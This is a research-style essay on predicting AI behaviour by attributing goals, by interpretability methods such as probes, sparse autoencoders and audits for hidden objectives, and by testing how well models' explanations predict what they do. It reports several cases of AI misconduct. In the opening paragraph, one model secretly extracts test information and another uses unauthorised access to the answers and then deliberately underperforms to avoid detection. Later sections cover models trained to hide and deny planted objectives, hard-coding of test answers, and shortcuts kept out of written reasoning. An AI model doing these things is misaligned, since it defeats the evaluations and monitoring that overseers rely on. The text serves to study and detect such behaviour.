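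Evidence from newer models comes mostly from observing them at work, not from experiments that change their beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such behaviour in current systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. An honest assistant would have reported the access, and an agent that wanted only the highest score on that task would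 have used the answers in full. Claude Mythos did neither, which fits an agent trying to avoid being caught. An observer could not say what it was protecting without knowing what it expected to happen if someone noticed.

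## Looking inside for goals, beliefs and plans

When a model's behaviour leaves its motive unclear, as happened with Claude Mythos, researchers who have the model's weights can look for the motive inside the network. They record the network's activity as it runs and try to work out which parts represent a fact, a plan or an aim. This helps with prediction only if the model uses the representations they find, and if those representations add to what its behaviour and written reasoning already show.

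### Activations, probes, circuits and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token, and the next layer adjusts them. In GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, each list has 2,880 numbers. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, but the activations depend on the text, so researchers study the activations to find what a model represents at a given moment.

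The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k, and gives that answer the score

score_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers train it on examples for which they know the right answer.

As in the Othello experiment, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A chess program might store the time of day but never use it to choose a move, so reading the time from its memory would not help an observer predict its next move. To check whether a probe is computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the model, researchers can train a second probe on the model's raw input and see whether it does just as well.

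Interventions are a better test of whether the model uses the information. For example, researchers can add w_k, the probe's weight vector for answer k, to the activations g and watch what the model does. This always raises the probe's score for k, to w_k · g + |w_k|², so the probe's output will shift toward k even if the model has no use for that information. The result is informative only if the model also starts to behave as though k were true.

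In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two prompts that lead to different outputs, copy some activations from one run into the same place in the other, and see whether the output changes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a variant that Meng and colleagues tried on the words "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the originals in one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer, certain middle layers mattered most. After the researchers retrained the model there to answer "Rome", it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. The edit affected more than one sentence, but it had less effect than changing a person's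 belief would.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that carry out a computation together. Circuits are hard to find because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express the activations as a much longer list of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Chalmers describes one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, about 100 of them active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed to correspond to something people can recognise. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

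Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a model's features affect one another between prompt and output. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". An observer could not tell from this answer whether the model had reasoned in two steps or memorised a similar sentence. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer, alongside a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

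### Beliefs and desires in the mechanism

Observers cannot tell what a system believes or wants from a list of its active concepts. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, which fits both an instruction to kill people and an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents that a war has broken out might believe it, want it, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing *propositional attitudes*, and Chalmers proposes a programme of *propositional interpretability*, which would identify a system's attitudes from its mechanism.

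His long-term aim is *thought logging*, a system that would list an AI's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Reading such a log would be like taking the intentional stance with the beliefs and desires already worked out.

Dennett and Davidson expected interpreters to work from behaviour. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a person and had to work out what that person believed, wanted and meant. Nobody knows that much about a human brain, but developers have nearly that much knowledge of an AI system. To infer attitudes such as beliefs and desires from these facts, Chalmers draws on two principles. The first is that an internal state may represent something because it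 carries information about it, as a neuron that fires at edges represents edges. The second is that a state may represent something because of how the system uses that state. Probes provide evidence about the information a state carries, and interventions provide evidence about its use. Chalmers notes that information is a poor guide to abstract concepts such as democracy, and that several interpretations often fit the way a state is used.

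Chalmers names further difficulties with each method. To train a probe for a belief, researchers need to know when the proposition is true, which is easy on an Othello board but hard in realistic situations. They must also choose the proposition beforehand, so they cannot use a probe to find a thought that nobody anticipated. Sparse autoencoders can reveal things researchers did not anticipate, but mostly concepts rather than propositions. A feature for sycophancy may be active when a model flatters someone, even if the model is not representing flattery. A model's written reasoning is in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities, but it can be an inaccurate account of what happened inside the network or lack the important parts.

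Goals are harder to find than beliefs. When a probe is trained to detect the position of an Othello piece, a researcher can check its output against the board. Checking a probe for a goal requires independent information about the model's goals, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

Chalmers also considers the objection that an AI system has no mind and so cannot have attitudes. He proposes setting aside the question of minds and using a wider notion of attitudes, on which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal for it. He accepts that describing a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than describing its attitudes. He thinks attitudes are still worth finding because people can understand them, and because they give reasons and reveal generalisations that a description of the algorithm may miss.

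### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tried to read an agent's picture of its surroundings and compare it with what the agent did. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, could see the whole of a grid made of text characters and had to reach a goal in it, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open floors to mazes.

In the behavioural tests, which came first, the agent chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the agent wasn't relying on a simple habit such as heading right. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

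The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. In another grid, where one of two equally short routes passed a useless key, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at length how to collect keys and open doors. An observer who assumed only that the agent wanted to reach the goal would have predicted most of its moves correctly, but would have had no reason to expect detours toward the key.

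To look for the agent's beliefs about the grid, the researchers trained probes on activations from just before the model began its written reasoning. Each probe classified a cell from these activations and the cell's coordinates. On 11-by-11 grids, linear probes were right only 39% of the time. Probes with an extra layer, which can pick up more complicated patterns, were right about 70% to 75% of the time across grid sizes. The resulting maps usually marked the correct cells for the agent and the goal, but they also marked several neighbouring cells and showed the walls poorly. Even in the largest grids, the best guess at the agent's or the goal's position was off by less than two steps on average.

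These maps suggest why the agent made wrong moves. It might not have been pursuing the goal, or it might have been pursuing it with a faulty picture of the grid. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. A purely behavioural score would have counted all of them against the agent's goal-directedness.

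The figure is less useful for prediction because it covers only moves that the observer already knows to be wrong. Over all moves, 86.9% were among the best in the real grid and 82.5% were among the best on the decoded map. The published rates imply that, of every 1,000 moves in the smallest grids, about 13 fitted only the decoded map and about 86 fitted only the real grid, compared with about 128 and 131 in the largest grids. In grids of either size, an observer who assumed that the agent saw the grid correctly and took a shortest route would therefore have done at least as well as one who used the decoded map.

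Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded maps did worse because their method used a single cell for the agent and another for the goal, which discarded the maps' uncertainty about both positions. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid. But each additional position allows more moves to count as correct, so this comparison is biased towards the maps.

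They also trained a decoder to read the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% before. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, and all of the first seven 3.8%. Guessing would get five moves right about once in 1,000 attempts, so the activations contained some information about the longer route, but too little to predict it. Reasoning made the map harder to read, however, and the accuracy of decoding it fell from 75% to 60%.

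The last experiment tested whether the agent used the maps that the probes found. The researchers made pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal stood in different places, chosen so that no move was best in both. They copied the activations of a single layer from one run to the other 456 times, and the agent's move never changed. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but replacing every activation for the grid is much like showing the model a different grid, and doing so just before the answer is much like giving it a different answer. The experiment therefore does not establish that the maps guide the agent's moves.

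The study also did not locate a desire in Chalmers's sense. The probes identified which cell was the goal, which is a fact about the grid. The researchers prompted the agent to go to that cell but did not look for an internal state that represented wanting to go there.

### Plans that steer behaviour

Evidence that a network uses its plans is stronger for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A box can get stuck in a corner, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that other researchers had designed without an explicit model of the game, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent played better when it had extra time before moving, as a planner would, but a large collection of rules of thumb might have produced the same improvement.

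Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning only if it formed possible sequences of actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let the results influence what it did. They trained a probe to read two things from the agent's network for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either output could also be "never". The researchers could get the correct answers only by letting the agent finish the level, so a successful probe was predicting the agent's future behaviour. The probe used 32 numbers from the network for each square and had only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself. It did far better than probes that read the board directly.

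The decoded directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent seemed to evaluate an obvious route, detect that it would not work and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate. During training, these plans appeared at about the same stage as the agent began to benefit from extra time.

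To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

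| Intervention | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Changing a single layer was enough here, unlike in Arghal and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the Sokoban network has a separate set of numbers for each square, so the researchers knew where to look, whereas a language model has no such layout. The interventions changed only the agent's route. The agent still put the boxes on the targets, so the experiment found its plans but not whatever made it pursue that outcome.

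Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler kind of plan in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that it didn't improvise until it needed a rhyme, even though it writes one token at a time. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at the line break, the probabilities for the last word changed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

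The planned word also influenced the words that led up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time, often restructuring the whole line to fit it. An observer who could read such features could often predict how a line would end before the model wrote it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

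### Searching for a hidden objective

An observer seldom knows in advance which plan or goal to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how training scored it and to conceal that objective. They asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model, and three found it. This shows that a hidden objective can be found, but four teams are too few to establish which tools work best. Taylor and colleagues ran a different exercise on models that deliberately underperformed in tests, and found that investigators could not identify these models from behaviour alone.

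People cannot repeat such a search once they know the answer, so later studies replaced them with AI investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inserting flaws into code for training other AI systems. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them to deny it.

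The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

| Tools available | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuing plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, and writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
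| Chat, and continuing a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Chat, and internal activity altered to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools work without access to the model's internals, though they let the investigator control the format of the text as well as its content, which an ordinary user can't do. A second AI wrote a varied set of prompts for each tool, and without these prompts the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

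Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by between three and four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. An investigator who did not know how a suspicious model had been trained could not tell beforehand whether such tools would help.

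Two cases illustrate the difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight when a sparse autoencoder pointed it toward features about regulation. It succeeded 14 times with *activation oracles*, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but 15 times with each of two behavioural tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped reveal this. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the bias.

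The investigator did not always draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Altering a model's activity to make it more honest sometimes led it to confess to faults it did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest current model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

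### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Deliberately planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find by looking inside a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools for looking inside models on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, explained a program with a function called randomNum. It said that randomNum(10, 2) gave numbers from 2 to 9, but the function gave numbers from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When an AI investigator changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies.

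The researchers collected well over a thousand such claims about each of two models. Half described edits that had changed a behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and the rest described edits that had changed it by no more than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the conversation and the proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would make a large difference. In some conditions it could also consult an internal tool up to five times. The comparison measures simulatability, treating the tool's output as the explanation.

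The tools included activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a *natural-language autoencoder*. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains how researchers train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. They judge a description by how accurate the reconstruction is. An accurate reconstruction can show that the description preserves information about the activation, but not that the model uses that information.

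None of the tools improved the predictions. With Gemma, the predictor's chance of ranking a true claim above a false one stayed within about one percentage point of its chance from the conversation alone, even when it could consult each tool more or less often or examine more or fewer tokens. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

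The tools' output affected individual predictions, sometimes by revealing a memorised association, but it misled the predictor about as often as it helped. Descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever included a causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included that link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

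This helps to explain why the same tools do better at finding planted behaviours. A model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active internally even when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often something in the prompt, which the observer can already see, but the observer still needs to know which of the many things in the prompt mattered.

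Karvonen and colleagues' test leaves out the strongest mechanistic evidence, because it let the predictor read activations but not change them. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. This rule would have excluded the interventions on the Sokoban agent and the poems. The researchers also chose behaviours that a clear edit to the prompt could explain. Internal tools may be more useful when no such edit exists, for instance when investigators want to know whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. But the tools' accuracy is also difficult to check in those cases.

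### Cost, coverage and the language of goals

The behavioural alternative is cheap, and anyone who can send a model prompts can use it. Each investigation in Karvonen and colleagues' evaluation typically included 10 to 15 experiments and cost about $1.90 in fees, plus the cost of running the model under study. Mechanistic work needs the model's weights and a lot of preparation. Lindsey and colleagues had to train a 30-million-feature replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku before they could trace anything. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their internal tools because it was too long and noisy for the investigator to use.

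Circuit analysis also explains only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and they did not explain how the model decides which earlier tokens to draw on. A circuit found on one prompt may not operate on another, so an observer who uses it to predict behaviour under distribution shift has to establish where it applies, just as they would with a goal.

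Some mechanisms are very different from what an observer would guess from the behaviour. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. An observer could predict 95 from either the school method or the goal of adding correctly, but would need to know about the two pathways to have a reason to expect a particular kind of error if one of them failed.

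Researchers often describe what they find inside a network in terms of goals and beliefs. Arghal and colleagues write about cognitive maps, Bush and colleagues about plans, and Lindsey and colleagues about planned words. AuditBench describes one of its hidden behaviours as a model secretly wanting its users to become attached to it. Readers can learn from these terms what a pattern of activity is for, which they could not learn from a list of activations. But using the terms also means taking the intentional stance within a mechanistic description, so a label such as "plan" or "desire" needs testing like any other attribution.

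Suppose engineers found a feature in the imagined coding agent that became more active as the agent got closer to passing its tests. They might call this a desire for the tests to pass, or a belief that the tests were about to pass. To find out which, they could amplify the feature while several tests were still failing. The agent might stop early if this made it believe it had nearly finished, but it should keep working if this strengthened its desire to pass.

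## What people can predict after each kind of explanation

Engineers who found such a feature in the coding agent would still have to explain it to the agent's users. They could say that the agent wants the tests to pass, or that a pattern of activity grows stronger as more tests pass. Which explanation is more useful depends partly on what the listener can do with it.

Research on explanations often fails to separate whether people find an explanation satisfying, trust the system more, or predict its behaviour better. For example, if a car brakes and displays "slowing to protect pedestrians", the driver may like the message and trust the car more, but be no better at predicting whether it will brake for a dog. The best-known experiments on how people explain robots and self-driving cars did not measure prediction.

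### Explaining a self-driving car

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animated videos of traffic seen from above. Each person watched seven of 14 scenes and wrote four answers about a blue car in each one:

- a *descriptive* answer, saying what the car did;
- a *teleological* answer, saying why it took these actions over others to reach its goal;
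- a *mechanistic* answer, saying how the scene influenced it;
- a *counterfactual* answer, describing changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

Another 382 people then rated 986 of these answers, none of them descriptive. Each person rated 13 answers on five-point scales for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. The raters also answered whether each explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

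The teleological and mechanistic answers scored slightly higher on quality than the counterfactual ones, by an estimated 0.09 and 0.10, so asking for purposes did no better than asking for influences. But the more an answer seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions, the higher its ratings for quality and trust, and this predicted both ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured. People also mentioned purposes without being asked, using phrases such as "wait to" or "in order to" in 38% of the descriptive answers. Telling half of the writers that the blue car was self-driving made no significant difference to how much the explanations mentioned goals or to their quality scores.

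Three limitations weaken these results as evidence for goal attribution. The same people rated both how much an answer mentioned goals and how good it was, so someone who liked an answer may have rated it higher on both. The counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scene, but raters judged how well the answer explained what the car had actually done. The "mechanistic" answers mentioned things like pedestrians and road markings, not the car's software, so the study did not compare goals with a mechanistic description of an AI system.

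Gyevnar and colleagues also describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne that did measure prediction. Participants saw the decisions of a simple program that judged whether people had drunk too much alcohol to drive. Some read a mechanistic explanation, for example that a person was over the limit because they had drunk five units. Others read a counterfactual explanation, for example that the person would have been under the limit if they had drunk three. Participants predicted the program's decisions better after counterfactual explanations. One likely reason is that a counterfactual also gives the result for a second case, which narrows down where the limit lies. A self-driving car responds to far more than one number, so one extra case would show people much less about how it behaves.

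### Explaining a robot

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) tested the intentional stance more directly in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* They made 34 stories, each with three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub and two explanations. One explanation referred to mental states, such as curiosity, and the other to the robot's design, such as the calibration of its motors. For each story, 106 people moved a slider toward the explanation they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mental).

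The average was 40.73, a slight lean toward mechanistic explanations. Averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78 even though the robot was always the same, so the situation mattered a great deal. Among the 89 people with no experience of robots, 62 leaned toward mechanistic explanations overall and 27 toward mental ones. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that people sometimes take the intentional stance toward robots, partly because the average was well above 0. That is an easy test to pass, because the slider started at 50 and anyone with mixed opinions would score above 0.

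The stories were fictional, so neither explanation was correct and the researchers could not have measured accuracy. Later work has refined this kind of measurement. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) validated a version that also asks people to rate descriptions of a robot's behaviour. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* examines whether a robot's humanlike behaviour changes the stance people take, and whether their pupil size predicts that stance. Participants in that study did not have to predict what the robot would do.

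Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people treat robots and humans alike. Marchesi and colleagues describe a study by Sam Thellman and others that attributed the same behaviour, such as baking a fantastic cake or burning one, to either a person or a robot. People explained the behaviour in terms of mental causes in both cases, but were less confident in their ratings of the robot. But the review *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which areas associated with thinking about other minds became active with human partners but not with artificial ones. It also describes a study in which people ascribed intentions to humans significantly more often than to robots or computers.

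Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle also studied how people explain what robots do. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) cites their work as evidence that people naturally apply everyday psychological concepts to robots. People may do so because these concepts help them predict behavior, as Dennett thought, but studies of what people say cannot establish that.

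### Measuring what an explanation adds

Researchers test whether an explanation improves prediction by measuring its simulatability. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor first sees a question, a model's answer and a new question, and guesses how the model will answer the new one. The predictor then reads an explanation of the model's original answer and guesses again.

Suppose an observer correctly predicts a model's answers to 60 of 100 new questions without explanations and to 72 with them. The *simulatability gain* is 12 percentage points. An observer who was already right 90% of the time could not gain that much, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

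normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

In the example this is 0.12 / 0.40, or 0.3, so the explanations produced 30% of the possible improvement. Raising another observer's accuracy from 90% to 93% would also give 0.3. Zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative number means they misled the observer overall.

The average gain can hide cases where the explanations made predictions worse. A gain of 12 points could mean that the explanations corrected 12 wrong predictions and made no right ones wrong, or that they corrected 26 and made 14 right ones wrong. Someone relying on the explanations to avoid accidents would much prefer the first result.

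Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this test to explanations that language models write freely. In one example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there do not commonly eat pork. This explanation was sensible and factually correct. Anyone who read it would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was also hard to find in Casablanca, but it said the opposite.

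Chen and colleagues measured *precision*, how often people's inferences from an explanation matched the model's answers to new questions. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 80% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But readers could infer an answer to only a little over half of the new questions. The researchers did not measure how well people would have predicted without the explanations, so precision does not show how much the explanations helped.

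Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation. This is direct evidence that an explanation can satisfy people without helping them predict accurately. It also suggests that training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more useful for prediction.

### Later tests of language models' explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which newer models have since overtaken. The models made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave and what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. The researchers paired each case with a similar one, usually differing in at most two features. If a model changes its answer when only the patient's age changes, a good explanation of its first answer should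 have mentioned age.

The predictors were five other language models. Explanations improved their accuracy at predicting every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Larger models gave more useful explanations in the Qwen 3 family, but this pattern did not hold among the commercial models. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the tested models' answers varied between runs. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have had a normalised gain of 78%, while the actual gain was 36%.

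Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
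| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations consistently helped predictors more than explanations written by other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. But the other models' explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible reason for the answer, which another model could work out from the case and the answer alone, much as an observer does when taking the intentional stance.

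A model could also have the small remaining advantage without observing its own workings. If it generally treats age as important in heart disease, it will tend both to mention age and to be influenced by it. Karvonen and colleagues tested for self-knowledge by training two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour and each other's, using the same kind of data for both tasks. For each model, the other's predictions were as accurate as its own, so the experiment gave no evidence that either had private knowledge of itself.

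This sort of training does make models better at predicting themselves. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues added a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint. Training on other kinds of behaviour raised the model's accuracy to about that of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. On new cases, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

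Asking people to make the predictions is a more direct test of what an explanation does for a user. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

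The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One participant read that programs such as the National School Lunch Program provide lunches only to eligible students, and inferred the model's answer about whether students were guaranteed lunch. Explanations did not help when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Persuasive details that had no bearing on the model's next answer sometimes made predictions worse. One participant abandoned a correct prediction after reading a comparison between mail carriers and people with more dangerous jobs.

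In the same study, AI predictors gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. They could also decline to guess, so part of this gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people answered, an AI predictor made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found GPT-4 a reasonable substitute for human readers, but on the narrower task of judging what an explanation logically implied. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with AI predictors may therefore be much larger than people would get.

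### Whether a model's stated reasons are its goals

When a model explains an action by naming an aim or a principle, a user may take this to be the goal behind the action. The results so far give this some support, since the stated reasons help predict what the model does in similar cases. But in Mayne and colleagues' tests, they helped least with moral dilemmas, where a user would most want to know a model's values. The normalised gain was 6% for moral dilemmas, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

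In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, although its stated principle required going straight on again. An observer who ignored the explanation and assumed that the model preferred to spare women would have predicted both choices correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar. The researchers collected only one answer to each version, so chance may have played a part.

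Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors were wrong. Mayne and colleagues think that models mainly have trouble describing how they use complicated information. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the new case changed a person's education, but not if it changed race or sex. A model trying to hide prejudice would probably produce the reverse pattern. However, Mayne and colleagues also point out that these tasks gave models no reason to misreport.

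Training could create such a reason. Mayne and colleagues cite work by Baker and others on settings where models may try to disguise their reasoning, and say it is still unclear how results from harmless tasks carry over to those settings. Suppose developers penalised the coding agent whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut, such as changing a test instead of repairing the program. The agent could avoid the penalty by doing the job properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

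An observer who counted only the shortcuts the agent discussed in its reasoning might then conclude that the agent was becoming less inclined to take them. Users therefore cannot tell from the reasoning alone how much to rely on it. They need to know whether training rewarded or punished particular statements. This is knowledge from the design stance, and usually only the developer has it.

A stated reason is therefore best treated as the model's hypothesis about its own goal. Suppose the coding agent changes a failing test and says the test was out of date. If that was its reason, it should leave the test alone on a similar job where the test is current and the program is at fault. Probes and interventions can sometimes provide a further check, as when Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not add numbers the way it described.

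### Designing systems that invite goal attribution

Designers can encourage people to think of a system as having goals, for example by giving it a face or having it say "I want to help". One argument for doing this is that people already think this way and that a single goal can summarise a lot of behaviour. Gyevnar and colleagues note that someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual one is closed. A passenger who knows that a car is heading home can therefore predict what it will do at many closed roads without being told about each one. De Graaf and Malle argue that AI systems should explain themselves in everyday psychological terms so that people can judge accurately how much to trust them.

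Bridewell thinks designers should go further and give systems internal states that work like human intentions. People frequently become frustrated with assistants such as Siri, on this view, because they expect the software to understand goals and plans and it does not. When people say that somebody intends to do something, they expect several kinds of behaviour:

- The person has considered some options, settled on one and will usually stick to it.
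- The person can say what they are trying to do.
- If something blocks the way, they will look for another way or ask for help.
- They will not adopt a plan that they believe they cannot carry out.

The attribution would be more useful for a robot with all these abilities, because users who relied on it would usually be right. Bridewell warns against merely borrowing the words. Engineers have long built programs with components called beliefs, desires and intentions, but these components have only some of the features people associate with those terms. People who say that AlphaGo "discovered" a surprising move may be covering up the lack of an adequate explanation.

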